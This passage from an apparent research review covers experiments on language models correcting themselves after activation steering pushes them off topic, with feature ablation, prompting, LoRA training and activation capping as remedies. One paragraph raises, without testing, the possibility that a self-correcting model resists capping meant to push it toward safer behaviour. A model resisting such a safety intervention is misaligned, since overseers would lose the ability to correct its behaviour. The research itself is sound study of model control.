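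Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies, and in 3.8% of all its replies the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, all smaller, improved in less than 1% of replies. Without the push, no model restarted in 7,892 replies. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude replies that drifted back to the topic without comment.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features that help produce the restarts. They compared the model's activity on answers that matched their questions with its activity on answers paired with the wrong questions, and found 26 features that differed. Setting these features to zero cut restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero made no clear difference. On 20 new questions, setting the 26 features to zero cut successful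 restarts by 30% to 45%. This is causal evidence that the features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened without them.

In another control, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and had Llama continue them without the push. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In the matching comparison with the push still on, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of the restarts helped. The off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a correction, without the model having to detect the interference with its activity. But these openings came from replies in which Llama had already corrected itself once, and it still didn't restart explicitly in most of the new runs.

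Once a model has returned to the topic, self-conditioning can help keep it there. With the push on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when they started from nothing and 30.4 when they followed on-topic text. The text Llama wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement. That may be an underestimate, because they appear to have selected episodes in which the correction succeeded, which would raise the 54.5 score.

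Prompting the model to stop and return to the topic after going astray raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. LoRA training on artificial examples of self-correction also made the smaller Llama-3.1-8B restart more often, without changing the proportion of restarts that improved the answer. Like Ye and colleagues' result, this suggests that a model can learn to write in the form of a correction more easily than it can learn to correct its mistakes.

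Self-correction could also work against activation capping. A model that resists being pushed off topic might also resist being pushed toward safer behaviour, since it cannot distinguish the two. McKenzie and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Keeping the consistency that users want

A remedy should weaken the influence of bad earlier text without making a model drop a good plan or a tone the user asked for. The studies tested for these side effects much less thoroughly than for the unwanted behaviour.

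| Remedy | Behaviour tested | Length of test | Effect on wanted consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Expressed distress | 3 to 8 turns, and up to 20 with a provoking user | Not tested |
| Training on corrections | Skipped steps in maths | One solution | Not tested |
| Training to abandon drafts | Errors after a wrong draft | One reply | Worse use of correct drafts |
| Activation capping | Harmful replies in character | One reply, plus a few longer case studies | Qwen still played a role in one case study |
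| Prompting for self-correction | Off-topic text | One reply | Not tested |

General ability tests can't fill this gap, because most of their questions don't depend on the model's earlier answers. A model could do as well on these tests as before and still lose track of a decision it made three turns earlier.

The models given these remedies all date from before 2026, including Gemma 3, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3. Lu and colleagues note that their capping experiments included no reasoning models, so capping may work differently in many current products.

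Better tests could follow the pattern of Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which measures both how much a wrong draft hurts and how much a correct one helps. A similar test for tone could use a model's own gloomy replies in two conversations. In one, the user has asked for a bleak short story and now wants the next chapter. In the other, the user has rejected several answers to a puzzle and now asks an unrelated question. A successful remedy would keep the next chapter bleak and make the answer to the unrelated question calm.
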